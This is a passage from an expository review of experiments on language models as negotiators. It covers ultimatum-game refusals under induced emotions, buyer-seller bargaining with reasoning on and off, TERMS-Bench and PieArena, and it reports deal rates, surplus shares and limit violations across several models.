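Researchers can also study refusals by changing the responder's mood. Psychologists have found that sad people refuse unfair offers more often than people in a neutral mood, and that disgust also increases refusals. *Sparks of Rationality* tests for the same effects in language models, mainly in the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B.

The test covers every whole-dollar offer below half of each sum from $5 to $15, for a total of 47 unfair splits ranging from $1 out of $15 to $7 out of $15. The model sees one split at a time and answers only "accept" or "reject", so it responds to an actual offer rather than stating a minimum in advance.

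The researchers induced emotions either by prompting the model to take on a feeling or by adding a set of numbers to its internal activations while it wrote, chosen to push its text towards that emotion. Qwen3-4B and most of the other models refused more offers under either sadness or disgust, as people do. The main exception was the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, which responded to emotion more weakly or in the opposite direction.

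These results show how emotion moves a model away from its neutral behavior, but not whether reasoning makes it accept lower offers. When Qwen3-4B chose between gambles and sure payments with reasoning on, it almost always took the option worth more on average. A responder that also chose the higher payoff in the ultimatum game would accept all 47 offers, but the researchers did not report whether Qwen did so when neutral.

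The emotion effects could well come from recall of published studies, as the researchers suggest. Psychologists published the sadness result in 2007 and the disgust result in 2010, so a model told that it is sad could work out the expected answer without any aversion to unfairness. The written reasoning fits this explanation, since models given an emotion in the prompt tended to treat it as a premise and reason from it to a choice.

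The second method's results are harder to explain as recall because the method adds no words to the prompt. Recall is still possible, though, because the added numbers make the model write in an emotional tone, and the training data also contain plenty of text about what people in that mood do.

Araujo and Uhlig, however, concluded from their models' explanations that copying published results played little or no part in their own experiment. They also warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its answer, which weakens their conclusion. A better test would combine the emotions with unfamiliar payoffs, such as the 40 points for refusing that Bin Tareaf used. If a sad responder is only repeating published results, it should then make predictable mistakes.

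### Greedy, fair and selfless responders

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told each proposer and responder to be greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings. Six models played copies of themselves in every pairing under five sets of reasoning instructions, with ten games per combination, for 2,700 games in all.

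Unlike in the ordinary game, the players had up to five rounds to divide $10, and the proposer made a new offer after each refusal. They lost the money only if the responder refused the fifth offer. Refusing earlier cost nothing, so even a responder with no envy had reason to refuse in the hope of a better offer.

Two of the six models were reasoning models: o3-mini and the same imitation of DeepSeek's R1 that Araujo and Uhlig used. When both players were greedy and had no extra reasoning instructions, the DeepSeek responder usually accepted in the first round and got 12% of the money. The o3-mini responder held out for almost five rounds and got about 40%. Each model played against itself, so some of this gap may come from the proposers, but it is hard to see a common effect of reasoning in these results.

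The instructions to reason are a cleaner comparison, because they varied within each model. One was to think step by step, and three were to consider the model's own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Yadav and colleagues report that considering both brought accepted offers closer to human norms, but they set these norms themselves as rough ranges, such as at least 60% for a greedy responder. Most effects of the assigned beliefs held up in a second analysis that allowed for similarities among the ten games in each condition, but most effects of the reasoning instructions did not.

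A later check with newer models showed that those beliefs can strongly affect which offers a model accepts. As a fair responder facing a greedy proposer, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected offers averaging about $2.50 until the last round, then settled for half. As a selfless responder, it accepted 10% or 11% in the first round of every game. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 also settled for about half as fair responders. Changing the assigned belief changed Claude's accepted share by about 40 percentage points, far more than turning on reasoning changed any threshold in Li and Shirado's experiment. The check did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

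The fourth model, GPT-5.4 nano, accepted an offer in only 30% of games in two conditions, both with selfless proposers. In one of them, the greedy responder accepted three deals that gave it nothing, while the offers it refused mostly seem to have given it 60% or more. The model most likely confused its own share with the other player's, so the low acceptance rate probably isn't a sign of tough bargaining.

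Yadav and colleagues write that their original six models showed no such breakdown, but their results include several conditions with selfless proposers in which a non-reasoning model never reached a deal. The two original reasoning models reached a deal in at least half of the games in every condition.

### The cost of accepting anything

GPT-5 mini's average threshold comes to about two cents out of $10, or $23 out of $10,000. A proposer who knew this could keep almost everything. In a single deal, accepting is still the best choice for a responder who wants only money. (Accepting a contract that loses money is another matter, and a mistake even for a responder with no envy.)

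Accepting low offers becomes a problem when the other side can learn the lowest offer a model will accept. Suppose a proposer offers 20% of the pot in each of three deals but would raise the offer to 40% after one refusal. A responder who always accepts earns a total of 60% of one pot. A responder who refuses the first offer earns nothing from that deal but 40% from each of the next two, for a total of 80%. A company that bargains with the same model thousands of times could find this minimum by lowering its offers until the model refuses.

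A model that accepts low offers is easy to exploit, but nobody exploited the models in the experiments of Li and Shirado or of Araujo and Uhlig. The models only stated what they would accept.

A model that bargains for a person can also accept deals that the person would have refused. For someone with α = 1, a 10% share is worth 0.1 − 0.8, or −0.7, so she would much prefer no deal. The model can't account for this preference unless she states it. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, DeepSeek's model set its threshold about 11 points lower when advising a person than when deciding for itself, while Llama 3.2 3B set its about 30 points higher.

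Refusing low offers also protects other responders. A responder who turns down a 10% offer loses 10% of the sum, while the proposer loses 90%, so proposers who expect even occasional refusals have good reason to offer more.

Li and Shirado tested this willingness to punish more directly. In one game, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. The reasoning version punished less often in all five model families. Turning reasoning on cut the punishment rate from 92% to 74% for Claude and from 96% to 57% for Qwen.

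When the partner had wronged someone else, reasoning again had different effects across model families, lowering punishment in the OpenAI, Google and Qwen pairs and slightly raising it in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, where it was already above 90%. With reasoning on, Claude was therefore slightly more demanding as a responder and slightly more willing to punish on a stranger's behalf, but less willing to pay to punish a partner who had let it down.

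## Does more reasoning win a larger share in buyer–seller bargaining?

A responder in the ultimatum game can only take or leave one offer. Buyers and sellers can make several offers, argue for them and hide their limits, so a model that reasons well has more ways to profit. It can close more deals, agree on terms that create more surplus, or take a larger share of that surplus. As long as large and small deals split in about the same way, these multiply:

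average gain = deal rate × average surplus per deal × surplus share

A buyer's average gain alone can't show whether reasoning made a model take more from the seller, because the buyer also gains more by closing more deals. Suppose a buyer closes 80% of its negotiations, and each deal creates $100 of surplus, which the two sides split equally. Each side gains an average of $40 per negotiation. If the buyer closes 90% instead, both averages rise to $45. If it still closes 80% but takes 56% of the surplus, its average also rises to about $45, but the seller's falls to about $35.

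### More reasoning on both sides

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and varied the reasoning effort of one of them, GPT-5.2. In their game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. The two negotiate a quantity q and a total payment T. The buyer knows whether customer demand D will average 80 units or 40, and the seller knows only that both are equally likely. Their expected profits are:

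- buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T
- seller: T − 30q

The term E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the buyer expects to sell, since it can't sell more than it ordered (q) or more than customers want (D). When demand averages 80, the best order is 80 units, which cost $2,400 to make. The buyer expects to sell about 76 of them for $4,560, so the surplus is about $2,160. The buyer and seller would split it evenly if the buyer paid $3,480.

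The parties alternate offers and messages for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without a deal. Each extra round multiplies the value of a party's profit by its discount factor, which both sides know, so a party keeps 90% of the value with a factor of 0.9 but only 40% with a factor of 0.4. Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party plays its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly from the other's offers. In this equilibrium, the parties would agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

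In the reasoning experiment, GPT-5.2 bargained with itself at three levels of effort.

| Reasoning effort | Mean rounds | Surplus achieved, ignoring delay | Surplus achieved, counting delay | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

Every negotiation ended in a deal. More reasoning effort shortened the talks, which preserved more of the surplus. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort. The differences in the buyer's share could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

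The paper reports 480 negotiations for this experiment in one place and 720 in another. The 480 are the new negotiations, run at low and high effort. The 720 also include 240 at medium effort that Liang and Xu reused from their main experiment. The table covers all 720.

This was self-play, so the result could only show whether extra reasoning on both sides favors the buyer or the seller. It doesn't rule out an advantage for a side that reasons more than its opponent.

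The experiment could also have missed a modest shift between the roles. The seller's share rose with each increase in reasoning effort, by about 5 points from low to high, but the published test statistic implies a margin of error of about 5 points for that difference. The test also treated differences caused by the discount factors as noise, and accounting for them might have given a clearer answer.

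### More reasoning on one side

Another research group built two test beds to train models to bargain. The group also used them to run ordinary models with reasoning on and off against the same opponents, which comes closer to answering the question.

In the first test bed, from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each model played the buyer. It bargained four times over each of 128 Amazon products against a seller played by a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each side knew its own price limit but not the other's, and they had six turns to agree. The software blocked any response in which the seller went below its cost.

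The researchers call their measure of the split the bargained ratio:

(budget − price) / (budget − cost)

The measure includes only completed deals, so it is the buyer's share of the surplus. Violations are buyer offers above the buyer's budget. The table gives each figure with reasoning off and then on.

| Buyer | Deal rate | Buyer's share in deals | Budget violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% → 91.8% | 42.9% → 43.8% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
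| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.9% → 91.8% | 32.9% → 32.7% | 1.6% → 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% → 77.5% | 40.3% → 34.9% | 0.4% → 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 58.4% → 67.0% | 12.7% → 17.2% | 9.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.9% → 66.8% | 5.0% → 9.5% | 25.4% → 6.3% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 closed more deals but took about the same share of each. Liu and colleagues also report an overall reward, which is the buyer's share if there is a deal, 0 if talks fail, and −1 if the buyer exceeds its budget or breaks the required format. GPT-5.4's average reward rose from 0.354 to 0.402. By our calculation, about two thirds of that gain came from closing more deals. The rest came about equally from a slightly larger share, which may be due to chance, and from no longer exceeding the budget.

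DeepSeek-V3.1's published share of 32.7% also looks unchanged, but it is slightly inconsistent with the other published figures. A reward of 0.324 at a deal rate of 91.8% implies a share of about 35%, so its share may have risen slightly.

Among the other three models, gpt-oss-120b's share fell by about 5 points, while Qwen3-30B's rose by almost 5 from a very low base. The share of gpt-oss-20b rose by a similar amount, but that rise is less certain.

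An average over completed deals can also hide an improvement in bargaining. If reasoning lets a buyer close difficult deals that leave it with little, those deals lower its average share, even if it does better on the easier ones. Comparing shares only on products where both modes reached a deal would remove this problem.

The GPT-5.4 buyer showed much the same pattern against a stronger seller, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Turning on the buyer's reasoning raised its deal rate from 84.8% to 91.4%. The published shares are 16.1% without reasoning and 18.2% with it, but they seem to count failed talks as zero. With reasoning on, the share and the reward are both exactly 0.1823, and an average over completed deals alone could not equal the reward when 8.6% of talks failed. Dividing by the deal rate gives about 19% of each deal without reasoning and 20% with it. The buyer's share was therefore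 less than half what it won against the Qwen seller, with or without reasoning, and its own reasoning hardly changed that share.

The second test bed, from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests sellers. One seller deals with three buyers in separate conversations. It can send seven messages in all and at most three to any one buyer, so it must choose whom to pursue. One buyer has a low budget, one a medium budget and one a budget at or above the list price. All three open with offers of 25% to 30% of the list price, so these offers don't reveal which buyer can pay the most. The buyers are copies of a Qwen3 model that the group had already trained to bargain hard.

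The measure here, the seller surplus extraction ratio, also covers completed deals only:

(price − cost) / (list price − cost), up to a maximum of 1

This ratio measures how profitable a sale was, but not the seller's share of the surplus, because it uses the public list price instead of the buyer's budget. One product, a stroller organizer, lists at $34.99 and costs the seller $18.75. Selling it for $25 gives a ratio of 38% whatever the buyer's budget. But the seller took 32% of the surplus if the buyer could have paid $38.37, and 88% if the buyer's limit was $25.83.

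Liu and colleagues also ran a market with five buyers, nine messages and unrestricted opening offers. The table again gives each figure with reasoning off, then on. The deal rates and violations (sales or offers below cost) are for the market with three buyers.

| Seller | Deal rate | Extraction, three buyers | Extraction, five buyers | Below-cost violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.3% → 68.0% | 11.5% → 18.1% | 26.2% → 42.1% | 0.4% → 0.0% |
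| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.9% → 50.8% | 19.2% → 14.8% | 35.0% → 30.7% | 3.9% → 3.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 49.2% → 63.8% | 12.0% → 12.8% | 32.5% → 31.3% | 7.4% → 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.0% → 35.9% | 5.5% → 6.2% | 21.4% → 28.1% | 38.3% → 3.9% |

GPT-5.1 is the clearest case of a model that got better prices by reasoning. Its extraction ratio rose by more than half in both the three-buyer and five-buyer markets. With reasoning on, the average number of buyers it contacted rose from 1.7 to 2.9 in the three-buyer market and from 1.1 to 3.8 in the five-buyer market. Yet the share of its deals that went to the buyer with the largest budget fell from 43% to 38% with three buyers and from 69% to 47% with five. Its extra profit must therefore have come from getting better prices from the buyers it dealt with, rather than from finding the richest one.

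DeepSeek-V3.1 extracted 4 points less with reasoning in each market. These differences are about twice their standard error, so they are probably real but less certain than GPT-5.1's gains. In the market with three buyers, it also closed slightly fewer deals, but its average reward rose from −0.041 to 0.016 because it committed fewer rule violations, such as messaging a buyer who had left or getting the format wrong. Average reward rose with reasoning for all four sellers in that market, even though DeepSeek-V3.1 extracted less, so reward alone is not a reliable measure of how hard a seller bargains.

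The prompts in both test beds required every model to write a private "thought" before each message, so even the models with reasoning off planned a little. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a longer chain of reasoning. Each test bed also compares reasoning on and off in only one role, with GPT-5.4 as a buyer in one and GPT-5.1 as a seller in the other, so we can't tell whether their results differ because of the role, the market or the model.

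### Breaking one's own limit

Reasoning reduced violations of the model's own limit in all nine comparisons in the two tables. Some differences are tiny, such as that for gpt-oss-120b, whose rates amount to two violations in 512 negotiations without reasoning and one with it. Others are large, especially for Qwen3-30B. Without reasoning, it exceeded its budget in a quarter of its negotiations as a buyer and went below cost in more than a third as a seller.

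Liang and Xu found a similar gap between models. They divided their nine models into three capability tiers and counted contracts that gave one party a negative expected profit. Models reached such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest tier, 0.6% in the middle tier, and none in the strongest. Within the weakest tier, the rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, but 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model of these three.

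This difference may not come from reasoning, because GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are also the oldest models in the study. Capability also matters by itself, since the rate fell from 5.4% for the smallest of three Qwen3 models to zero for the largest. The results from the test beds are better evidence that reasoning helps, because they compare the same model in two modes.

Most of the losing contracts look like arithmetic errors. In 79% of them, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. A buyer can easily make this mistake by assuming that every unit will sell. If it orders 80 units at a resale price of $60, it expects $4,800 in revenue, but because demand may fall short, the correct figure is about $4,560. A buyer that pays $4,700 would therefore expect to make $100 when its expected result is a loss of $140. When average demand is 40 units, the same mistake also overstates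 revenue by about $240, but the surplus is only $960, so the buyer has less room for error. Consistent with this, buyers with low demand accepted losing contracts more often than buyers with high demand (6.3% of cases against 3.9%).

Both sides had instructions to refuse loss-making offers, so these contracts were not deliberate sacrifices. They also aren't evidence that one side tricked the other, because each model was bargaining with a copy of itself.

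### Patience, developer and opponent

The split varied much more between developers than between levels of reasoning effort. When models bargained with themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. The order stayed the same when Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts.

Among OpenAI's models, buyers played by GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model, took an average share of 39.8%, between GPT-5.2's 37.9% and GPT-5-mini's 41.9%. But GPT-4o-mini's average was less stable than GPT-5.2's. When Liang and Xu doubled the resale price to $120, GPT-4o-mini's average rose to 67%, while GPT-5.2's rose only to 41%.

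Patience had a strong effect as well. With discount factors of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, buyers took 40% of the surplus on average. With the factors swapped, they took 71%. The equilibrium shares are about 13% and 91%, so the models responded in the right direction but stayed much closer to an even split.

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variance in the buyer's share. Their calculation included patience, the level of demand, who proposed first and the model's tier, which together explained only 15% of all the variation. Patience explained 14%. The calculation left out the developer, so the 90% figure isn't evidence that patience matters more than the choice of developer. The two are about equal in percentage points, with a gap of 31 points between the extreme patience settings and 30 points between OpenAI's and Alibaba's averages.

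These averages come from self-play, so a high share for the buyer may only mean that the same model is a weak seller. When Qwen3-Max played both roles, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. Liang and Xu then ran 1,440 negotiations between the strongest models from the three developers, with each model playing both roles. The last column averages the two roles.

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Average |
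|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60% | 27% | 44% |

Qwen3-Max was still a good buyer against other models, but its share fell to 60%, from 91% in self-play. Gemini 3 Pro split nearly evenly with itself, with the buyer taking 54%, but did better than both other models when it bargained with them. Swapping the roles within a pair changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points.

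Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 took 52% as the buyer and 65% as the seller, or about 59% on average. Both models reason, so the difference in their shares reflects overall capability and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In Project Deal, a marketplace run by Anthropic, more capable agents likewise got better prices. GPT-5.2 also held out 0.43 rounds longer as a seller to GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini did as a seller to GPT-5.2, whereas talks got shorter when Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort.

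### High deal rates and poor shares

In all these experiments, the opponent is another model whose behavior is hard to predict. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a scripted opponent instead. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, formulas determine the opponent's offers, acceptances and refusals, and a language model only puts them into words. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations over a single price, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right result was no deal.

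The table covers the negotiations in which a deal was possible. The last column is the deal rate times the share in deals, so failed talks count as zero. The fixed rule in the bottom row is a simple program that moves each new offer 30% of the remaining distance towards its own limit.

| Negotiator | Deal rate | Share in deals | Share, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
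| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |

Doubao had the highest deal rate of any model but took almost 18 points less of each deal than Claude Opus 4.6. The fixed rule closed as many deals as Doubao and took even less. A negotiator that keeps conceding can easily close nearly every deal, so a high deal rate is weak evidence of skill. A very low deal rate is still a bad sign, since GPT-4o-mini failed to close almost half of its possible deals and also did poorly in those it closed.

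Waiting gets a better price from the scripted counterpart, because in each round it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit. Suppose a seller with a limit of $100 asks for $150 and moves a fifth of the remaining distance each time. Its next prices are $140, $132 and $125.60. A buyer with a limit of $160 who accepts the first price gets 17% of the surplus, and one who waits for the fourth gets 57%. The actual steps vary with how urgent and how aggressive the counterpart is. Waiting might work less well against another model, which could wait too.

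TERMS-Bench doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Zhang and colleagues ran each model at the highest reasoning level it supported. It does show that models with high reasoning settings can still bargain differently. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same developer, yet their shares in deals were almost 8 points apart. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason, did poorly, but it is also much older than the other models, so its result may have other causes.

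GPT-4o-mini seems to have accepted losing contracts in Liang and Xu's supply game more because it had trouble calculating its limit than because it was willing to accept bad deals. It had to work out that limit from a quantity and an uncertain demand. In TERMS-Bench, where the prompt stated its price limit, it never agreed to a price outside the limit, even when no good deal was possible.

### Why better reasoning may leave the split unchanged

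Better arithmetic can help both parties. In Liang and Xu's game, sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between the two levels of demand. For a buyer with high demand, an order of 60 creates a surplus of about $1,795, while an order of 80 creates $2,160. If the parties split the surplus evenly, each earns about $180 more from the larger order. A model can also protect itself by avoiding contracts that would lose it money, without taking more from the profitable ones.

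Closing more deals helps both sides, because failed talks leave both with nothing. Faster agreement also preserves value for both. With discount factors of 0.9, a deal after 2.53 rounds keeps about 85% of its profits, compared with 81% after 2.95 rounds. GPT-5.2 made this kind of gain when it reasoned more.

A party that waits for a better offer can gain at the other's expense, and reasoning might help a model recognize when to wait. But if reasoning leads both sides to wait, their efforts mostly cancel out and both lose value to the delay. Self-play would then show little change in the split, even though reasoning might give one side an advantage over an opponent that didn't reason. GPT-5.1's higher prices as a seller could reflect such an advantage.

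Missing information also limits what reasoning can achieve. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues gave some models the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and attitude, based on everything that had happened so far. No amount of reasoning could produce a better inference. These probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's usual results and those of a near-optimal strategy, while telling the model the true values closed the whole gap. GPT-4o-mini hardly benefited even from the true values.

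Reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal it already has in the negotiation. When Liang and Xu paired models from different developers, all the models ran at medium reasoning effort. Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning covered which side could better afford to wait, and it claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offers. GPT-5.2's reasoning covered fair splits and covering costs. Longer reasoning could help GPT-5.2 find a fair split sooner without leading it to ask for more.

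## What does reasoning change when several issues are negotiated at once?

When two parties bargain over a price alone, every extra dollar for one comes from the other. Most contracts also cover other issues, such as a start date or a place of work, and the two sides rarely care equally about each one. Each side can then give way on what matters less to it in return for more of what matters most, which negotiation researchers call logrolling. A reasoning model could use logrolling to make both sides better off, or it could keep most of the gain.

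### How trading concessions creates value

Suppose X and Y negotiate over two issues and get nothing if they don't reach a deal. Issue A is worth 60 to X and 20 to Y, and issue B is worth 20 to X and 60 to Y. They can give each issue to one side or divide it.

| Deal | X gets | Y gets | Total surplus | X's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50% |
| X takes A, Y takes B | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% |
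| X takes A and half of B | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| X takes both | 80 | 0 | 80 | 100% |

Trading the issues instead of splitting each one raises the total surplus by half and leaves the shares unchanged. If X then takes half of B, X's share rises to 70% but the total falls, because X gains only 10 from that half while Y loses 30. A study needs both the total and the shares to describe a deal, since they can change independently. The first and last deals in the table, for example, look equally good if judged only by the total.

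A smaller share of a larger total can also be worth more than an even split. If X takes A and a quarter of B, X gets 65 and Y gets 45. Y gets only 41% of the total, but 45 is more than the 40 Y would get if they split everything evenly. A counterpart that finds the trade and keeps somewhat more than half can be better to deal with than one that is fair but misses the trade.

To make the trade, the parties have to learn each other's priorities. Y could tell X that B matters most. But X could then pretend to care about B too and demand something for giving it up, and they might end up with the 70–30 deal. Reasoning could help X both work out Y's priorities from Y's offers and plan the pretense.

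### Three dialogue games with reasoning on and off

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in three games, each played in English, German and Italian. Every model played with a copy of itself.

Deal or No Deal is the closest to the example above. Two players divide a set of objects that they value differently. One sample game has two balls, two hats and a book. Player A values each ball at 4 points, each hat at 1 and the book at nothing. Player B values the book at 6 and each ball or hat at 1. The players tell each other what they value most, then A takes both balls and a hat for 9 points and B takes the book and the other hat for 7. No other division gives a higher total. The players have five turns to talk before each secretly submits a list of the objects it wants, and if the lists conflict, both get nothing. Players are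 told to maximize their own points in half of the 40 games and the sum of both players' points in the other half.

In Air Balloon Survival, players on a sinking balloon must agree which of 15 or 35 items to keep within a weight limit. Each player's values for the items are private. In Clean Up, each player sees only their own grid of objects, and the players must agree on moves that make the two grids identical. Clean Up tests coordination more than bargaining because the players have the same goal.

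The score multiplies the percentage of games that a model completes within the rules by the quality of the results in those games. When Deal or No Deal players cooperate, quality is their total divided by the highest possible total. When they compete, it depends on whether one player could still have gained without the other losing. In Air Balloon Survival, Hakimov and colleagues divide each player's result by the best that player could have achieved alone, then take the harmonic mean of the two ratios (twice their product divided by their sum), which is low if either ratio is low. We can apply all three measures to the deals between X and Y.

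| Deal | Total, as a share of the best total | Could one side gain at no cost to the other? | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 67% | Yes | 50% |
| X takes A, Y takes B | 100% | No | 75% |
| X takes A and half of B | 83% | No | 53% |
| X takes both | 67% | No | 0% |

Under the competitive measure, X could take everything and the deal would still get the maximum score, because Y could gain only if X lost something. The other two measures fall when the split is very uneven, but a low score could also mean that the players missed a trade. So none of these scores measures exploitation, and self-play couldn't show which model takes more, whatever the measure.

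The table gives the scores out of 100 in English without and then with reasoning. The last column averages all three languages.

| Model | Deal or No Deal | Clean Up | Air Balloon Survival | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 → 87.9 | 75.2 → 99.8 | 80.1 → 98.0 | 61.1 → 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.7 → 75.7 | 77.3 → 96.6 | 82.2 → 97.5 | 61.4 → 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 90.1 → 94.4 | 81.9 → 85.5 | 26.2 → 83.8 | 62.6 → 86.6 |
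| Nemotron Nano 9B | 4.0 → 18.5 | 35.1 → 28.5 | 13.2 → 14.3 | 10.8 → 15.2 |
| Qwen3 80B | 22.5 → 57.9 | 35.8 → 87.9 | 0 → 88.7 | 19.0 → 75.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5 → 24.3 | 28.1 → 4.1 | 40.9 → 2.3 | 35.7 → 15.1 |

Each of the first four rows compares one model with reasoning on and off. The last two rows each compare two related models. The Qwen models are separate instruction and thinking versions, and the reasoning Llama is a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

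Reasoning clearly helped the GPT-5 models, Claude and Qwen, but the size of the gain depended on the game. In Deal or No Deal, GPT-5 gained 56 points and Claude only 4, because Claude already scored 90 without reasoning. In Air Balloon Survival, Claude gained 58 points and GPT-5 gained 18. Reasoning seems to have fixed each model's trouble with a particular game more than it improved a general skill at bargaining, since a general improvement would be expected to produce more similar gains.

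Some of that trouble was probably in following the rules. The software that runs Deal or No Deal ends the game after a formatting mistake, without letting the model try again. Qwen's score of zero without reasoning in Air Balloon Survival is also more likely to come from breaking the rules than from making 36 very bad bargains.

The combined score multiplies the percentage of games completed by their average quality, so it doesn't show how much reasoning improved the deals themselves. Neither percentage can be lower than the score, so with reasoning on, GPT-5 must have completed at least 87.9% of its English Deal or No Deal games, with an average quality of at least 87.9%. With reasoning off, its score of 32.3 could mean that it completed a third of its games and played them almost perfectly, or that it completed all of them but reached poor deals. Only the second would show that reasoning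 made GPT-5 better at finding trades.

The reasoning version of Llama did worse than the ordinary one in all three English games. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was made by distillation, which means training on another model's output. They had GPT-5 check 309 transcripts for loops, in which a model repeats the same action or thought at least three times. About a third of this Llama's chains contained a loop, compared with 0.2% of Claude's. But loops don't always ruin the result, since Qwen's average quality score was 79 even though 60% of its chains looped.

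Hakimov and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models adapt their strategy instead of just matching patterns. In one reasoning chain, Qwen considers what a pen might be worth to its opponent and what each side would then get, which is the kind of thinking that helps a player find trades, but it also loses track of which player it is. In 86% of games with quality above 50, most of the chains mentioned both the model's own role and the other player, compared with 67% of games below 50. This doesn't show that thinking about the counterpart produced the better deals, because the games come from five models of very different ability, and the better models may simply mention both players and reach good deals more often.

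### The cost of reasoning

Reasoning raised GPT-5's average score by 31.4 points, a relative gain of about half, but made it almost four times as expensive to run. GPT-5 mini came within 2 points of that score for less money, and Hakimov and colleagues rate it the most cost-efficient of the commercial models. Among the open models, Qwen wrote almost four times as many tokens as the others, largely because of its loops.

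The gains from reasoning didn't depend much on the language. GPT-5 gained 33 points in English, 37 in German and 25 in Italian. The open models reasoned almost entirely in English even when negotiating in German or Italian, while Claude reasoned in the language of the negotiation 84% of the time. Qwen still gained more than 50 points in each language, so reasoning in English did not prevent it from negotiating in another language. But English reasoning could be inconvenient for an Italian company that wants to read how its agent reached a deal.

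### Job offers and licenses in PieArena

The games in PieArena are closer to real contract negotiations. Zhu and colleagues adapted them from courses for business students, and the players exchange messages for up to six rounds. In two scenarios, SnyderMed and Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate salary, bonuses, start date, location, job assignment and benefits. The two sides disagree on some issues and want the same thing on others.

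In a third scenario, IP License, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve it. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm, which makes a trade possible. If the inventor puts the chance of approval at 60% and the firm puts it at 20%, a $100,000 bonus is worth $60,000 to the inventor but costs the firm only $20,000 in expectation. Each would expect to gain $20,000 by replacing $40,000 of the upfront payment with that bonus.

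Two other games are about a single price. In another, Site Purchase, no deal can work because the buyer wants to change how a site is used and the seller refuses to allow it. Zhu and colleagues used Site Purchase to screen models. Of the 232 that responded reliably, they excluded 83 that failed to walk away in at least one of six attempts. They chose their 13 models after further tests and added some newer ones during the study.

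Each model negotiated the SnyderMed job offer with a copy of itself 20 times. Twenty-three pairs of business students who had just finished a negotiation course played the same game and achieved 87.4% of the maximum surplus on average. GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and Grok 4 94.3%, all significantly more than the students. Six models did significantly worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5, at 80.0%. These averages leave out negotiations without a verified agreement.

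The three models that beat the students all reason by default, while Claude Opus 4.5 probably wasn't reasoning. But o4-mini-high, a small OpenAI reasoning model run at high effort, achieved only 78.0%, the second-lowest result. Reasoning may have helped the best models, but it didn't guarantee a good deal. PieArena doesn't compare any one model with and without reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the other differences between these models.

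Mistakes in arithmetic explain only part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 did the calculations in the multi-issue games correctly 99.6% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, did so only 5.4% of the time. Yet o4-mini-high was right 95.8% of the time and still left more than a fifth of the surplus unclaimed. To capture that surplus, a model also has to propose better packages.

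Another possible cause is that Claude Opus 4.5 settled on the same kind of acceptable package each time instead of searching for a better one. Its totals hardly varied from one negotiation to the next, while the students' varied a good deal.

### Claiming a share against other models

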